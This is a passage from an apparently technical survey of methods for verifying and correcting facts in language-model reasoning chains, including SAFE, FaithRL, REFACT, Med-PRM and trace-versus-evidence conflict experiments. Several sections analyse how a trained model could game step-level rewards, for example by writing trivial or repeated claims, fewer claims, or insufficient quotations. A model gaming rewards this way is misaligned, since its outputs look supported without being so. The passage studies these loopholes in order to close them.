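Stronger generators gained less. With SAFE, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rose from 85.0% to 88.0%, and GPT-5.4 mini from 86.7% to 90.0%. These tests used only 100 questions per dataset, so the gains are nine and ten more correct answers out of 300. GPT-5.4 mini's whole gain came from 2WikiMultihopQA. Its score on HotpotQA stayed the same, and it answered two fewer questions correctly on MuSiQue, where the smaller models had gained most.

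### Limits and cost of SAFE

The conditions of the main test were favourable to the verifier. Each question came with ten passages that included all the evidence needed, so the verifier never had to search for evidence elsewhere. Kwon and colleagues also excluded the questions whose evidence they couldn't express as connected triples. Some of these had wrong reference answers, but others were sound. Questions that are hard to express as triples are probably also hard for a verifier that expects one triple per step, so accuracy on the full datasets may be lower.

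The experiment with a missing passage, described earlier, comes closer to real use. With a search, accuracy reached 85.8%. The same three generators averaged 86.0% in the main test, where every passage was supplied, so the search made up for nearly all the loss. But only one passage was missing, and the others often gave the names needed to search for it.

Feedback helps only if the generator uses it. Kwon and colleagues saw cases in which the verifier correctly identified an error and described how to fix it, but the generator repeated the mistake. Accuracy levelled off after about three retries and sometimes fell slightly.

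SAFE reaches an accuracy above 84% with fewer than 15 model calls per question on average. Across 3,000 questions, its two models processed 144.2 million input tokens (pieces of text), or about 48,000 per question. The verifier accounted for more than two thirds of them. Most of this input was the same passages and earlier steps, repeated in each call. The system stored the results of earlier calls, so it had to compute only 15.9 million tokens anew, about 5,300 per question. The saving would probably be smaller if each step needed a new search, because the system would have to process every new passage.

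### Training a model to write supported steps

SAFE needs its verifier every time someone asks a question. Another option is to use a verifier during training, so that the model learns to write better-supported steps on its own. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) show the need for this in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, reporting that reasoning models make substantially more false statements in long factual answers than models that don't reason first.

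The usual method is reinforcement learning. The model writes several chains for the same question, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes the chains with higher rewards more likely. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a lucky guess gets the same reward as sound reasoning, and training also reinforces false steps that happen to lead to a right answer. Rewarding supported steps should prevent this, but a model might then raise its score by writing fewer claims or by adding trivial ones that are certain to pass.

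### FaithRL: rewarding supported steps

*FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines a reward for the answer with a check on each step. If the model answered a share x of the questions correctly and a share y wrongly before training, a correct answer gets a reward of y, a wrong answer gets −x, and "I don't know" gets 0. If the question can't be answered from the documents, "I don't know" is the correct answer and gets y.

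This makes guessing unattractive. Suppose x is 0.592 and y is 0.163, the rates of Qwen2.5-7B on the MuSiQue questions. A guess with probability p of being right then has an expected reward of

0.163p − 0.592(1 − p)

This is positive only if p is above 0.592/(0.592 + 0.163), or about 78%. Below that, the model does better by saying it doesn't know, even if the question is answerable.

The second part of the method decides which steps to learn from. A larger model compares each sentence with a list of the facts needed to answer the question. The result determines what training does with the sentence:

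| Reward for the whole chain | Supported step | Unsupported step |
|---|---|---|
| Above the average for that question | Made more likely | Ignored |
| Average or below | Ignored | Made less likely |

This avoids crediting a false step because the answer happens to be right, or blaming a sound step for a later mistake. Gui and colleagues also tried giving the ignored steps some weight, but ignoring them completely worked best overall.

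The list of facts makes it hard to score well with trivial claims. For the MuSiQue question about Billy Giles, the list would include the facts that he died in Belfast, that Belfast is in Northern Ireland and that people there use the pound. "Ireland uses the euro" is true, but nothing on the list supports it, so it would count as unsupported. The verifier is also instructed to reject plans and restatements, but it sees each sentence without the earlier ones. If a model stated the same supported fact twice, both sentences could pass.

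*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues) instead rewards each fact in a chain that agrees with a knowledge source. Gui and colleagues argue that rewards of this kind can encourage facts that are correct but irrelevant. In their tests, Qwen2.5-7B answered 20.1% of questions incorrectly after training with KnowRL, up from 16.2% before. However, these tests used a competing team's version of KnowRL. Llama-3.1-8B also improved with it, from 30.4% wrong to 17.7%.

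With FaithRL, the share of supported steps in Qwen2.5-7B's chains rose from 51.4% to 82.5% during training. On average over three multi-hop datasets, in which some questions were unanswerable, the results were as follows:

| Model and training | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, rewarded for answers only | 82.8% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FaithRL | 82.4% | 7.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded for answers only | 80.7% | 16.1% |
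| Llama-3.1-8B, FaithRL | 84.3% | 9.8% |

The answer reward seems to account for most of the halving in wrong answers. With that reward alone, Qwen2.5-7B was wrong on 8.8% of questions and right on 79.8%. Adding the step check lowered wrong answers to 7.3% and raised right answers to 82.4%.

The model also became more cautious. On answerable questions, Qwen2.5-7B got 70.7% right and 8.7% wrong after training with FaithRL, compared with 78.2% and 16.2% after training on answers only. It answered "I don't know" to about 21% of these questions instead of 6%. Whether that is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

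FaithRL also seems to lead models to make fewer claims. Gui and colleagues tested the trained models on 1,319 school mathematics problems and compared each step with a reference solution. The FaithRL model wrote 4,838 steps, of which 74.1% were supported, while the model trained on answers alone wrote 5,728, of which 67.5% were supported. The share of supported steps is a poor measure by itself, since it rose here while their number fell from 3,867 to 3,584. The drop in steps doesn't look like a way of avoiding the check, because most of the missing steps were unsupported and accuracy rose from 72.3% to 86.9%.

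Training took 13.7% more computing time than training on answers alone. A bigger obstacle is the need for a list of necessary facts, which multi-hop datasets provide but most real questions don't come with.

### REFACT: quoting facts where they are needed

Jin, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *REFACT*, train models to quote their sources as they reason over long documents. A larger model first writes example chains that place a short quotation, marked with tags, before each claim that needs one. A smaller model learns to imitate these chains and then trains by reinforcement learning on a reward with four parts:

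| What earns the reward | Weight |
|---|---|
| The final answer is correct | 0.5 |
| Another model can answer the question from the quotations alone | 0.3 |
| The quotations come from the facts that the dataset marks as relevant | 0.1 |
| The tags and layout are correct | 0.1 |

One question was which body of water is near the birthplace of the footballer George Mills. The trained model quoted one sentence saying he was born in Deptford and another that puts Deptford on the south bank of the Thames, then answered correctly. The untrained model found the same facts but kept looking, and changed its answer to Deptford Creek.

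The second part of the reward discourages a model from quoting too little. If the model quoted only that Mills was born in Deptford, nobody could name the river from the quotation. This part also seems to matter most for accuracy. Rewarding the origin of the quotations without testing whether they were sufficient lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's average score from 57.5 to 56.5. Adding that test raised it to 58.4.

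A model could still get much of the reward without good reasoning. A correct answer with one relevant but insufficient quotation would get 0.7 out of 1. Quotations can be as short as a name, so "River Thames" alone might let the other model guess the answer, though it doesn't prove that answer. No part of the reward depends directly on what the model writes outside the quotation tags, so a false sentence between two accurate quotations lowers the reward only if it leads to a wrong answer.

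On LongBench, a set of questions about long texts, training raised the average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, from 53.0 to 55.3 for the smaller of two models and from 56.0 to 58.4 for the larger. The chains became much shorter, falling from 969 to 401 tokens in the smaller model. They quoted about 9 facts instead of 25, but the quoted facts matched the relevant ones better. On the harder LongBench v2, accuracy didn't improve, going from 27.7% to 27.6% for the smaller model and from 35.9% to 35.4% for the larger.

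Jin and colleagues also used passages from a test set with deliberately altered facts. On multi-hop questions, the smaller model gave a memorized answer instead of the one in the passage 20.7% of the time before training and 16.2% after. Training made the model more faithful to its source, but also more likely to repeat an error in it.

### Med-PRM: checking medical steps against guidelines

*Med-PRM* (Yun, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate model, called a process reward model, to score the steps of medical reasoning. This training requires many examples of good and bad steps. A common way to label steps automatically is to have a model continue the chain from each one several times and check whether it reaches the right answer. This fails on hard questions because the model may make mistakes in every continuation, even when the first step is sound.

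Yun and colleagues instead gave a large language model the question, the correct answer and retrieved medical texts, including clinical guidelines, and had it label each step as right or wrong. One chain included the claim that a blockage of the urethra in a fetus can cause too much amniotic fluid. According to the retrieved text, it causes too little, and the trained scorer gave low scores from that step onwards. Medical experts also judged 180 steps. For the steps from hard questions, the new labels had a correlation of 0.71 with the experts' labels, compared with 0.34 for the better version of the older method.

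Each chain's score is the lowest score among its steps. The system samples 64 chains and, once they are finished, uses these scores in the same weighted vote that He and colleagues used. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Llama-3.1-8B reached 78.2% accuracy with this system, compared with 74.9% for self-consistency on the same chains and 68.8% for a single chain.

Yun and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama on its highest-scoring chains. The fine-tuned model's accuracy was 67.2% with a single chain, slightly lower than before fine-tuning, and 79.2% with the weighted vote. The evidence therefore supports using the scorer to choose between answers more than using it to teach a model to reason.

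Trivial claims can't raise a chain's score under this rule, because only the weakest step counts. But each extra step is another chance of a low score, so the rule favours short chains. If a sound step had a 95% chance of a good score, every step would get a good score in 86% of sound three-step chains but only 63% of nine-step ones. Yun and colleagues left out chains with fewer than three or more than nine steps when they trained the scorer, partly to avoid shallow reasoning, but short chains still have an advantage when the system later compares scores.

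In a few areas, fixed rules can replace the model that checks each step. *Beyond Outcome Verification* applies this idea to judging the risk of bias in medical studies, where guidelines specify which questions to ask and how each answer affects the verdict, so a program can test every step against them. Training on these checks gave F1 scores up to 6.5% higher than training on the final verdict alone. The approach requires explicit rules for each decision, which don't exist for questions such as who directed a film.

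## Drawing the final answer from the corrected facts

After fact selection and generation, a model still has to answer the question using the resulting facts. The system's designer has to decide which model does this, whether it also sees the original chain of thought, and whether it may write new reasoning before answering.

To get the final answer, Zhao and colleagues give the edited chain to the original model, while He and colleagues drop the chain and give only the facts to the question-answering model UnifiedQA. They chose UnifiedQA partly because large language models were expensive or difficult to run.

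### Which model answers

He and colleagues compared UnifiedQA with GPT-3 on their 229 StrategyQA questions. GPT-3 either answered directly or wrote a chain of thought first. Each model received no facts, the facts from fact generation, or gold facts, which are the correct supporting facts that come with the dataset. The results, from 2022, were as follows:

| Answering model | No facts | Generated facts | Gold facts |
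|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, direct answer | 58.08% | 69.87% | 81.66% |
| GPT-3, chain of thought | 65.94% | 76.42% | 91.70% |
| UnifiedQA | 58.95% | 78.60% | 90.83% |

Without supplied facts, UnifiedQA scores 58.95% on these questions. Always answering no would score about 53%, not far below that, because about 47% of the answers are yes. UnifiedQA's much higher scores with facts must therefore come mostly from the facts.

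He et al. conclude that UnifiedQA copes better with noisy facts than GPT-3 does, but the evidence is weak. With generated facts, UnifiedQA answered 180 questions correctly and GPT-3 with a chain of thought answered 175. With gold facts, GPT-3 answered 210 and UnifiedQA 208. Neither difference is large enough to show which model is better for this step.

Letting GPT-3 reason made a clearer difference. With gold facts, it got 23 more questions right when it wrote a chain of thought than when it answered directly. So the last step can fail even when every fact is correct, as in the Mount Fuji example.

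The gap between generated and gold facts is larger still. With generated facts, UnifiedQA answered 28 fewer questions correctly, and GPT-3 with a chain of thought answered 35 fewer. The questions and answering models were the same in both conditions, so the facts must account for the difference. A failed search can't explain it either, because the generated facts came from the evidence paragraphs supplied with the dataset. Some of the generated facts were presumably wrong, and others were probably true but not the ones the question needed. Like fact selection, fact generation can't add a topic that the chain lacks.

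UnifiedQA got 49 questions wrong with generated facts and 21 wrong with gold facts, so better facts would eliminate more than half of its remaining errors. This target is optimistic, though, because gold facts come from people who already knew how to derive the answer.

Newer studies pass whole reasoning traces from one model to another. *CoT-X* (2025) tested 64 pairings of a thinking model with an answering model. Pairs from the same family generally worked best, and the best thinking model was not necessarily the best answering model. Pairing a thinking model of 32 billion parameters with an answering model of 7 to 14 billion kept much of the accuracy of using the large model for both steps and used less compute. This suggests that a smaller model is still a reasonable choice for answering from a list of checked facts, although such a list lacks the worked-out reasoning found in a trace.

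### Answering at once or reasoning further

A model given another model's reasoning can either answer immediately or continue reasoning. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the two by giving one model longer and longer portions of another's trace. Complete traces often led the receiving model to the right answer. When it was allowed to continue reasoning, even partial traces improved its results on every benchmark.

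When a model can reason freely before answering, it is harder to tell what the supplied text contributed. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) reports a test on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. With no reasoning in the prompt, DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 46.33% of the problems when it could write freely and none when it had to complete a phrase like "Thus, the answer is". With an intact chain in the prompt, accuracy was nearly the same in both settings.

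A model given corrected facts may reach the right answer without relying on them. GPT-3 with a chain of thought answered 151 of the 229 StrategyQA questions correctly without any facts, so some of its 175 correct answers with generated facts probably didn't depend on those facts. This is fine for someone who only wants the right answer, but checking whether an answer rests on the source requires comparing it with the model's answer without the facts.

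### When the old chain and the evidence disagree

Keeping the original chain is risky because it contains a conclusion as well as facts. Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, measured how often models repeat an old conclusion when the evidence in front of them contradicts it. They built the conflicts in five steps:

1. Take a two-step question from HotpotQA or MuSiQue, together with the paragraphs that answer it.
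2. Have a model propose a different answer of the same type, such as another city, and put it in place of the real answer throughout the paragraphs.
3. Have the model answer the question from each version of the paragraphs. Keep the pair only if it gives the intended answer both times.
4. Have the model under test write a trace from each version. Keep the pair only if each trace contains the answer from its own version and not the other one.
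5. Combine the trace from one version with the paragraphs from the other.

After step 3, 683 pairs from HotpotQA and 417 from MuSiQue remained. The number left after step 4 varied by model. For gpt-oss-20b, 533 HotpotQA pairs remained. Each pair provides two conflicts because the trace can come from either version.

Li and colleagues had the models answer in two ways, neither of which allowed further reasoning. In the first, continuation, the prompt contains the question and the current evidence, followed by the old trace inside the model's own thinking block, as if the model had just written it. The block then closes and the model gives a short answer. In the second, a separate answer call, the model gets a new request with thinking switched off, and the user's message contains the question, the old trace and the evidence, in that order.

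In one example, Gemma4-E4B, a small Google model, wrote a reasoning trace from paragraphs edited to give Jimmy Fallon a false birthplace. It then received the original paragraphs. When it continued the trace, it repeated the false conclusion, but when it was given the same trace and original paragraphs in a separate call, it answered from the paragraphs.

The table gives the percentage of conflicts in which each model's answer followed the current evidence:

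| Model | HotpotQA, continuation | HotpotQA, separate call | MuSiQue, continuation | MuSiQue, separate call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.0 | 78.0 | 11.8 | 62.1 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 13.6 | 74.2 | 9.5 | 59.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 14.1 | 60.1 | 10.7 | 40.7 |

When the trace and the evidence conflicted on HotpotQA, gpt-oss-20b repeated the trace's answer 69.4% of the time in continuation and 15.9% of the time in a separate call. The remaining answers matched both versions or neither. When the trace and the evidence agreed, the separate call was almost as accurate as continuation, with 96.2% of answers correct compared with 96.7%.

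The separate call changes how often the model follows its trace when the trace conflicts with the evidence, but the model still uses the trace. Removing the trace lowered gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on the HotpotQA pairs by 4.7 points under both methods, so the trace was equally useful in each.

Larger models were only somewhat better at following the evidence. On the HotpotQA pairs common to four sizes of Qwen3, answers in continuation followed the evidence 8.7% of the time with 4 billion parameters and 21.4% with 32 billion. Li and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the largest model in the study, only with a separate call, and it followed the evidence in 58.4% of conflicts.

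DeepSeek's average combines two kinds of conflict with very different results. Its answers followed the evidence in 77.9% of cases when the trace contained the made-up answer, but in only 38.9% when the trace contained the real one. The model has probably already learned some of the real answers, which makes edited evidence less likely to change its response. Correcting a false step normally resembles the easier case, where the trace is false and the source is true. In those conflicts, gpt-oss-20b's answers on HotpotQA followed the evidence 84.4% of the time in a separate call, but only 31.7% in continuation.

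### Input order, labels and distractors

Continuation and the separate call differ in where the trace appears, which text comes last and what the instructions ask for. To test how much the order matters, Li and colleagues put the evidence before the trace in the separate call. On HotpotQA, the share of answers following the evidence dropped from 74.2% to 37.8% for Gemma4-E4B and from 60.1% to 28.8% for Qwen3-14B. For gpt-oss-20b it dropped only from 78.0% to 70.8%, so most of that model's improvement must come from moving the trace out of the thinking block or from the new instructions, two changes that were made together.

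Models may also be less critical of text they take to be their own. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that models often fail to correct errors in their own output but correct the same errors when they come from outside. However, when Li and colleagues labelled the trace in the separate call as the model's own earlier reasoning, the models followed the evidence slightly more often, by 3 to 8 points. If models treat their own text differently, its position in the conversation seems to matter more than a label saying it is theirs.

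Irrelevant paragraphs can make a model less likely to follow the evidence. HotpotQA and MuSiQue supply such paragraphs, called distractors, alongside the useful ones. When Li and colleagues added them to the separate call, the share of conflicts in which gpt-oss-20b followed the evidence fell from 78.0% to 71.0% on HotpotQA and from 62.1% to 41.3% on MuSiQue. On HotpotQA, Qwen3-14B's share fell from 60.1% to 45.5%, while Gemma4-E4B's hardly changed. These results favour giving the answering model a few selected facts instead of everything the search returned.

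### Telling a model to check, or having it reason again

An obvious remedy is to ask the model to check its trace. Li and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-14B by adding an instruction to compare each step with the evidence and to follow the evidence if the two disagreed. They also tried renewed reasoning, in which the model writes a new trace from the current evidence and sees the old one only as notes that may be outdated or wrong. These are the results for the 638 HotpotQA pairs:

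| Method | Followed the old trace | Followed the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Continuation | 72.2% | 14.1% |
| Continuation with an instruction to verify | 73.6% | 12.9% |
| Separate answer call | 34.0% | 60.1% |
| Renewed reasoning | 4.4% | 86.6% |

The instruction to verify made no useful difference. Renewed reasoning came close to the 90.2% accuracy that Qwen3-14B had reached when it first reasoned from the same paragraphs. It used 145 generated tokens per answer instead of 77, counting the old trace in both cases. On MuSiQue, the answer followed the evidence in 80.8% of conflicts with renewed reasoning and 9.8% with the instruction to verify.

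The test of the instruction was rather unfair because the thinking block closed before the model could write anything, which left it no room to carry out the check. A model that could write out a comparison might do better.

Letting a model write more before it answers isn't always enough, though. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, ran a similar test with images. After a model had reasoned about a picture, they replaced it with a similar one that had a different answer, added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again" to the model's reasoning, and let it continue. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking answered 34.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 88.8% when it saw only the second picture. When the request to look again came in a new message from the user, it scored 85.4%, even though the old reasoning was still in the conversation.

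A note in the model's own voice can help if it makes clear that something has changed. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, inserted updates to mathematics and programming problems while models were still reasoning. In one problem, the lowest possible score changed from 0 to 1. Models often doubted the update and continued with the original problem, especially when the update came late. Adding a sentence in which the model accepts the update as genuine fixed this on two easier mathematics sets, but only partly on competition mathematics and programming. The models in the image test received no description of the change, which may be why a promise to look again helped so little.

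Neither group could run its main test on closed models, because those models' interfaces don't let outsiders insert text into the reasoning. Users of these interfaces therefore can't use continuation either, but they can send a separate call or ask for new reasoning.

### The last line of the trace

Much of an old trace's influence comes from its last line, which usually contains the conclusion. Li and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B different parts of their own traces on ordinary questions, with all the evidence present. With the last line alone, accuracy was within 2 points of accuracy with the full trace. Removing only that line lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 8.5 points.

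They also replaced the correct answer in the trace with the title of an irrelevant paragraph. Across four sizes of Qwen3, this made 40% to 64% of previously correct answers wrong, and the models often answered with the inserted title.

Any method that corrects facts one at a time can leave an outdated conclusion in place. Suppose an editor changes Aristotle's death date in R1 to 322 BC but leaves the sentence "Thus, Aristotle used a laptop." The corrected date contradicts the conclusion, but a model that relies mainly on the last line may still answer that he did. The method of He and colleagues avoids this by giving the answering model the supporting facts without the old answer.

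Some direct evidence supports passing on only the facts. Li and colleagues replaced the trace with sentences from the relevant paragraphs, cut to the same length. Accuracy stayed within 1.5 points of its level with the full trace on HotpotQA and was 2.2 to 2.7 points higher on MuSiQue. They used the datasets' annotations to pick the sentences, so a system that has to find them itself would probably do worse.

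### Rewriting the trace or adding evidence beside it

When a trace rests on bad evidence, one can add better evidence and keep the trace, or have the model write a new trace from the better evidence. Li and colleagues compared these repairs on 1,578 HotpotQA questions that gpt-oss-20b had answered wrongly under both answering methods. It had seen only distractors, so its traces usually lacked the facts it needed. The table gives the share of questions that each repair corrected:

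| Repair | Continuation | Separate call |
|---|---|---|
| Right paragraphs added beside the old trace | 4.1% | 32.4% |
| New trace written from the right paragraphs | 49.8% | 49.7% |

Once the model had written a new trace, it no longer mattered whether it answered in continuation or in a separate call. The pattern was the same on MuSiQue. Adding the paragraphs repaired 1.6% of the errors in continuation and 16.9% in a separate call, while rewriting the trace repaired about 43% either way.

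When the model had all the evidence from the start, removing distractors also helped more before the reasoning than after it. Qwen3-8B answered 35.0% of MuSiQue questions correctly with distractors present throughout, 39.5% when they were removed only before the answer, and 47.0% when they were removed before the reasoning as well. This supports correcting steps while a model writes the chain, before it reaches a conclusion.

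### Starting again from the sources

A system can also leave out the old reasoning. In *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (Diehl and Lim, 2026), a model chooses paragraphs to read and keeps notes on what it has found and what is still missing. When it stops reading, a new call to the same model receives the question and the exact text of those paragraphs, but not the notes or any earlier answer.

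In one example, the model had to name the aunt of Humphrey, 2nd Earl of Buckingham. Its input paragraphs identified Eleanor de Bohun as his mother and Mary de Bohun as Eleanor's sister, but it proposed a wrong answer. The new call used the same paragraphs and correctly named Mary.

Diehl and Lim compared the two answers on HotpotQA questions that required the model to search a large collection of Wikipedia introductions. The new call raised the word-overlap F1 score from 43.6 to 64.8 for GPT-4.1 Mini (909 questions) and from 55.0 to 61.9 for Claude Haiku 4.5 (409 questions). Some of this gain may come from better wording, since a shorter answer can overlap more with the reference. The new call also made some answers worse. GPT-4.1 Mini gained 254 exact matches with the reference but lost 33.

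A new answer generated from good evidence can still be wrong. In the main tests, where each question came with its own set of paragraphs, 2,758 of 6,000 answers didn't exactly match the reference. For 1,510 of these, the model had read every paragraph it needed. Exact matching rejects some correct answers that are worded differently, but 1,510 is high enough to suggest that many errors arise in the final inference, after the search has succeeded.

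### Designing the last step

A corrected fact placed next to an old conclusion may not change the answer. The safest design in these experiments is to have a model reason again from the corrected facts, with the old chain absent or marked as possibly wrong. If that takes too much compute, the next best choice is a separate call with the old conclusion removed and the corrected facts at the end of the prompt.

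The evidence for this has limits. Li and colleagues created their conflicts by editing paragraphs, and they kept only cases in which both traces contained a clear answer. Real traces are often less explicit, and a model might abandon a tentative conclusion more readily. The paired comparison of continuation and separate calls covers three fairly small models and two sets of English questions. Only Qwen3-14B was tested on renewed reasoning. The repair experiment with distractors is somewhat closer to real use because it used unedited evidence, and its results also favoured a new trace.

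A design that makes the model more likely to adopt corrections also makes it more likely to adopt bad ones. In half of the constructed conflicts, the trace contained the real answer and the edited paragraphs contained a false one. In these cases on HotpotQA, gpt-oss-20b adopted the false answer 71.7% of the time with a separate call, compared with 16.3% in continuation. If the search finds the wrong passage, or the model answering a verifying question misreads the right one, a system that discards the old conclusion loses a chance to resist the mistake. Checking each new fact therefore matters more when the answering model relies on the corrected facts.

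## What selection and generation do to accuracy

Correcting a chain of thought raises accuracy only if it repairs more answers than it spoils. He and colleagues compared fact selection and fact generation with simpler methods on their 229 StrategyQA questions. These are the results, from 2022:

| Method | Model that answers | Accuracy | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain of thought | GPT-3 | 65.94% | 151 |
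| Self-consistency | GPT-3 | 73.36% | 168 |
| Best-supported of nine chains | GPT-3 | 76.86% | 176 |
| Fact selection | UnifiedQA | 78.60% | 180 |
| Fact generation | UnifiedQA | 78.60% | 180 |
| Weighted vote of nine chains | GPT-3 | 79.91% | 183 |

Selection and generation tied, slightly ahead of the best-supported chain and slightly behind the weighted vote. The vote gives better-supported chains more influence but doesn't correct any facts, so in these results correcting facts was no more accurate than voting. But the test is too small to settle which works better, and the methods differed in more than how they treated facts.

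### How much of the difference could be chance

An accuracy of 78.60% on 229 questions has a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly lie between 73% and 84%. Every result in the table except the single chain falls within that range. The range slightly overstates the uncertainty in comparing methods, because they all answered the same questions, and any difference in accuracy between two methods comes only from the questions that one got right and the other got wrong.

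He and colleagues give only the totals, but these limit how strong the evidence for fact selection can be. In the most favourable case, selection would have got every question right that the best-supported chain did, plus four more. If the methods were equally good, each of these four disagreements would be like a coin toss, and four tosses all come out the same one time in eight. With more disagreements, some of them going the other way, a lead of four would be even weaker evidence. The weighted vote's lead of three over selection is also weaker evidence, since three tosses all come out the same one time in four.

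Selection's gain over a single chain is much harder to attribute to chance. Even if the two disagreed on as many questions as their totals allow (127), chance would produce a gap of 29 only about 1% of the time. But this comparison overstates the effect of the evidence, because selection also uses nine chains instead of one. Self-consistency, which uses nine chains and no evidence, already accounts for 17 of the 29 additional correct answers. The other 12 would be convincing only if selection and self-consistency disagreed on no more than about 30 questions.

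### What else differed between the methods

UnifiedQA produced the answers for fact selection and fact generation, while GPT-3 produced them for the other methods. When GPT-3 reasoned from the generated facts instead, it got 175 questions right, one fewer than picking the best-supported chain. Generation's small lead over picking a chain therefore disappears when the same model answers throughout. He et al. don't report GPT-3's score with the selected facts.

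All the methods that used evidence took it from StrategyQA's own paragraphs. When the weighted vote searched Wikipedia with BM25 instead, it got 178 questions right rather than 183, although the faithfulness function also changed. The study did not test selection or generation with BM25 search. Poor search results would probably reduce generation's accuracy more than selection's, because generation copies its new fact from the passage, while selection uses the passage only to choose between existing sentences.

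As with Verify-and-Edit, no baseline has GPT-3 simply read the paragraphs before it reasons, so some of the improvement may come from the paragraphs alone.

Selection and generation must often have passed identical facts to UnifiedQA, because they share a template chain and generation can fall back on the selected sentences. This makes their tie less surprising, but they may have answered different questions correctly.

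Accuracy on yes/no questions is also a poor measure of corrections, because a method could correct many facts without changing its accuracy. For example, if a method replaces "Get Low" with "Yeah" in the chain about Lil Jon, the answer is still no.

Selection and generation may have been less accurate than the vote because they discard useful information. Once they have built their list of facts, it no longer matters whether eight of the nine chains answered no or only five, whereas the vote keeps this information. One could correct all nine chains and then vote on the new answers, which would take roughly nine times the computation, but He and colleagues didn't try this.

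They also did not test selection or generation on the questions about time or the statements about tables. They tested generation with smaller models from the OPT family, and it was more accurate than a single chain of thought at every size. UnifiedQA produced the final answers in those tests too, so for the smallest models some of the gain may come from UnifiedQA being better at answering questions.

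### An illustration of where the methods should differ

Selection can find a fact only if at least one chain contains it. Suppose, for illustration, that a question depends on one fact, that the model states it correctly in 30% of its chains, and that the chains are independent. At least one of nine chains then contains the fact 96% of the time (1 − 0.7⁹), so selection can find it at most 96% of the time.

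The ceiling drops sharply if the model's knowledge is uneven. Suppose the model never recalls the fact on 40% of the questions and recalls it in 30% of chains on the rest. The ceiling is then 0.6 × 0.96, or 58%, and adding chains cannot raise it above 60%. The average rate at which a model gets facts right is therefore a poor guide to what selection can achieve, which depends heavily on how many facts the model never gets right.

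Generation depends on finding the right passage and reading it correctly. If the search finds the passage 80% of the time and the model then reads it correctly 85% of the time, generation succeeds in 0.8 × 0.85 = 68% of cases. On these assumptions, selection can reach higher accuracy when the model knows a little about everything, while generation does better when the model has real gaps in its knowledge.

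This is still too kind to selection, which also needs the passage. Without it, the verifier has no sound basis for preferring 322 BC to 2000. The table adds this requirement and also shows a system that can use either the model's own sentence or a newly generated one:

| Method | Recalled in 30% of chains on every question | Never recalled on 40% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Selection, if it could always spot the right fact | 96% | 58% |
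| Selection, if it needs the passage | 77% | 46% |
| Generation | 68% | 68% |
| Both, keeping whichever fact is right | 80% | 75% |

The last row is 0.8 times the chance that at least one of the two methods has the right fact once the search has succeeded. It supports the fallback that He and colleagues built into generation, at least if the entailment model can tell the right sentence from the wrong one. Real gains would probably be smaller, because facts that are easy to remember also tend to be easy to find. Many questions also need more than one fact. If a question needs two, and generation succeeds or fails on each independently, its 68% falls to 46%.

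Generation only tied with selection in the StrategyQA test, even though the supplied paragraphs brought the chance of finding the passage close to 100%, which should have favoured generation. GPT-3 may have generated most of the facts reliably enough for at least one chain to contain them, but the shared template and the fallback could explain the tie equally well.

### Do truer steps lead to better answers?

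Both methods assume that a model gives better answers when its steps are true. Gekhman and colleagues examined this with Gemini-2.5-Flash on two sets of 1,000 short factual questions, which the model had to answer without searching. SimpleQA-Verified contains realistic questions, and EntityQuestions uses templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?" The researchers sampled 100 traces for each question and had a model extract the facts from every trace. They removed facts that restated the question or gave away the answer, then had Gemini check the rest by web search.

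The table shows how often the final answer was correct:

| Facts in the trace | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 41.4% | 71.1% |
| At least one false | 26.4% | 32.2% |

The difficulty of the questions may explain part of these large gaps, since a model that knows little about an obscure novelist may get both the novelist's birthplace and the title of the novel wrong. The checking procedure adds to this problem because it counted a fact as false when the search found no evidence for it. Some facts labeled false were therefore only unverified, which is more likely for facts about obscure subjects.

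Gekhman and colleagues controlled for question difficulty by comparing traces with and without a false fact for the same question. They used questions with at least ten traces of each kind and excluded those that the model always answered correctly in both groups or never answered correctly in either. For each question, they plotted accuracy among traces with a false fact against accuracy among traces without one, then fitted a line. The slope was 0.84 on SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions. A line through the origin with a slope of 1 would mean that accuracy was the same in both groups.

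If the fitted lines pass close to the origin, a model that gets a question right in 50% of clean traces would get it right in about 42% or 43% of traces with a false fact. This gap is much smaller than the one in the table, where the share of correct answers on EntityQuestions falls by more than half, so most of the overall gap on that dataset seems to reflect question difficulty. Even the smaller gap may be exaggerated, because shares based on ten traces are noisy, and noise in the clean-trace shares also flattens a fitted line.

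### Choosing traces with true facts

One can also ask how much accuracy would improve if a system used only traces whose facts had passed the check. Gekhman and colleagues simulated this with the traces they already had, by working out the chance of a correct answer when drawing at random from different groups:

| Traces to draw from | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.9% | 56.9% |
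| Those that state facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Those that state only correct facts | 31.3% | 59.8% |

The total gain is 3.4 points on SimpleQA-Verified and 2.9 on EntityQuestions. On SimpleQA-Verified, two thirds of the gain comes from requiring the trace to state any facts, and the other 1.1 points come from requiring those facts to be correct. On EntityQuestions, the split is about even. The simulation leaves out 25 questions from SimpleQA-Verified and 39 from EntityQuestions because at least one of the groups was empty for each of them.

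This resembles choosing the best-supported chain more than fact selection, since it picks whole traces and corrects nothing. It also requires a web search for every fact in several traces to gain only three points. For short factual questions, searching for the question itself would probably help more.

### Meaningless filler also raises accuracy

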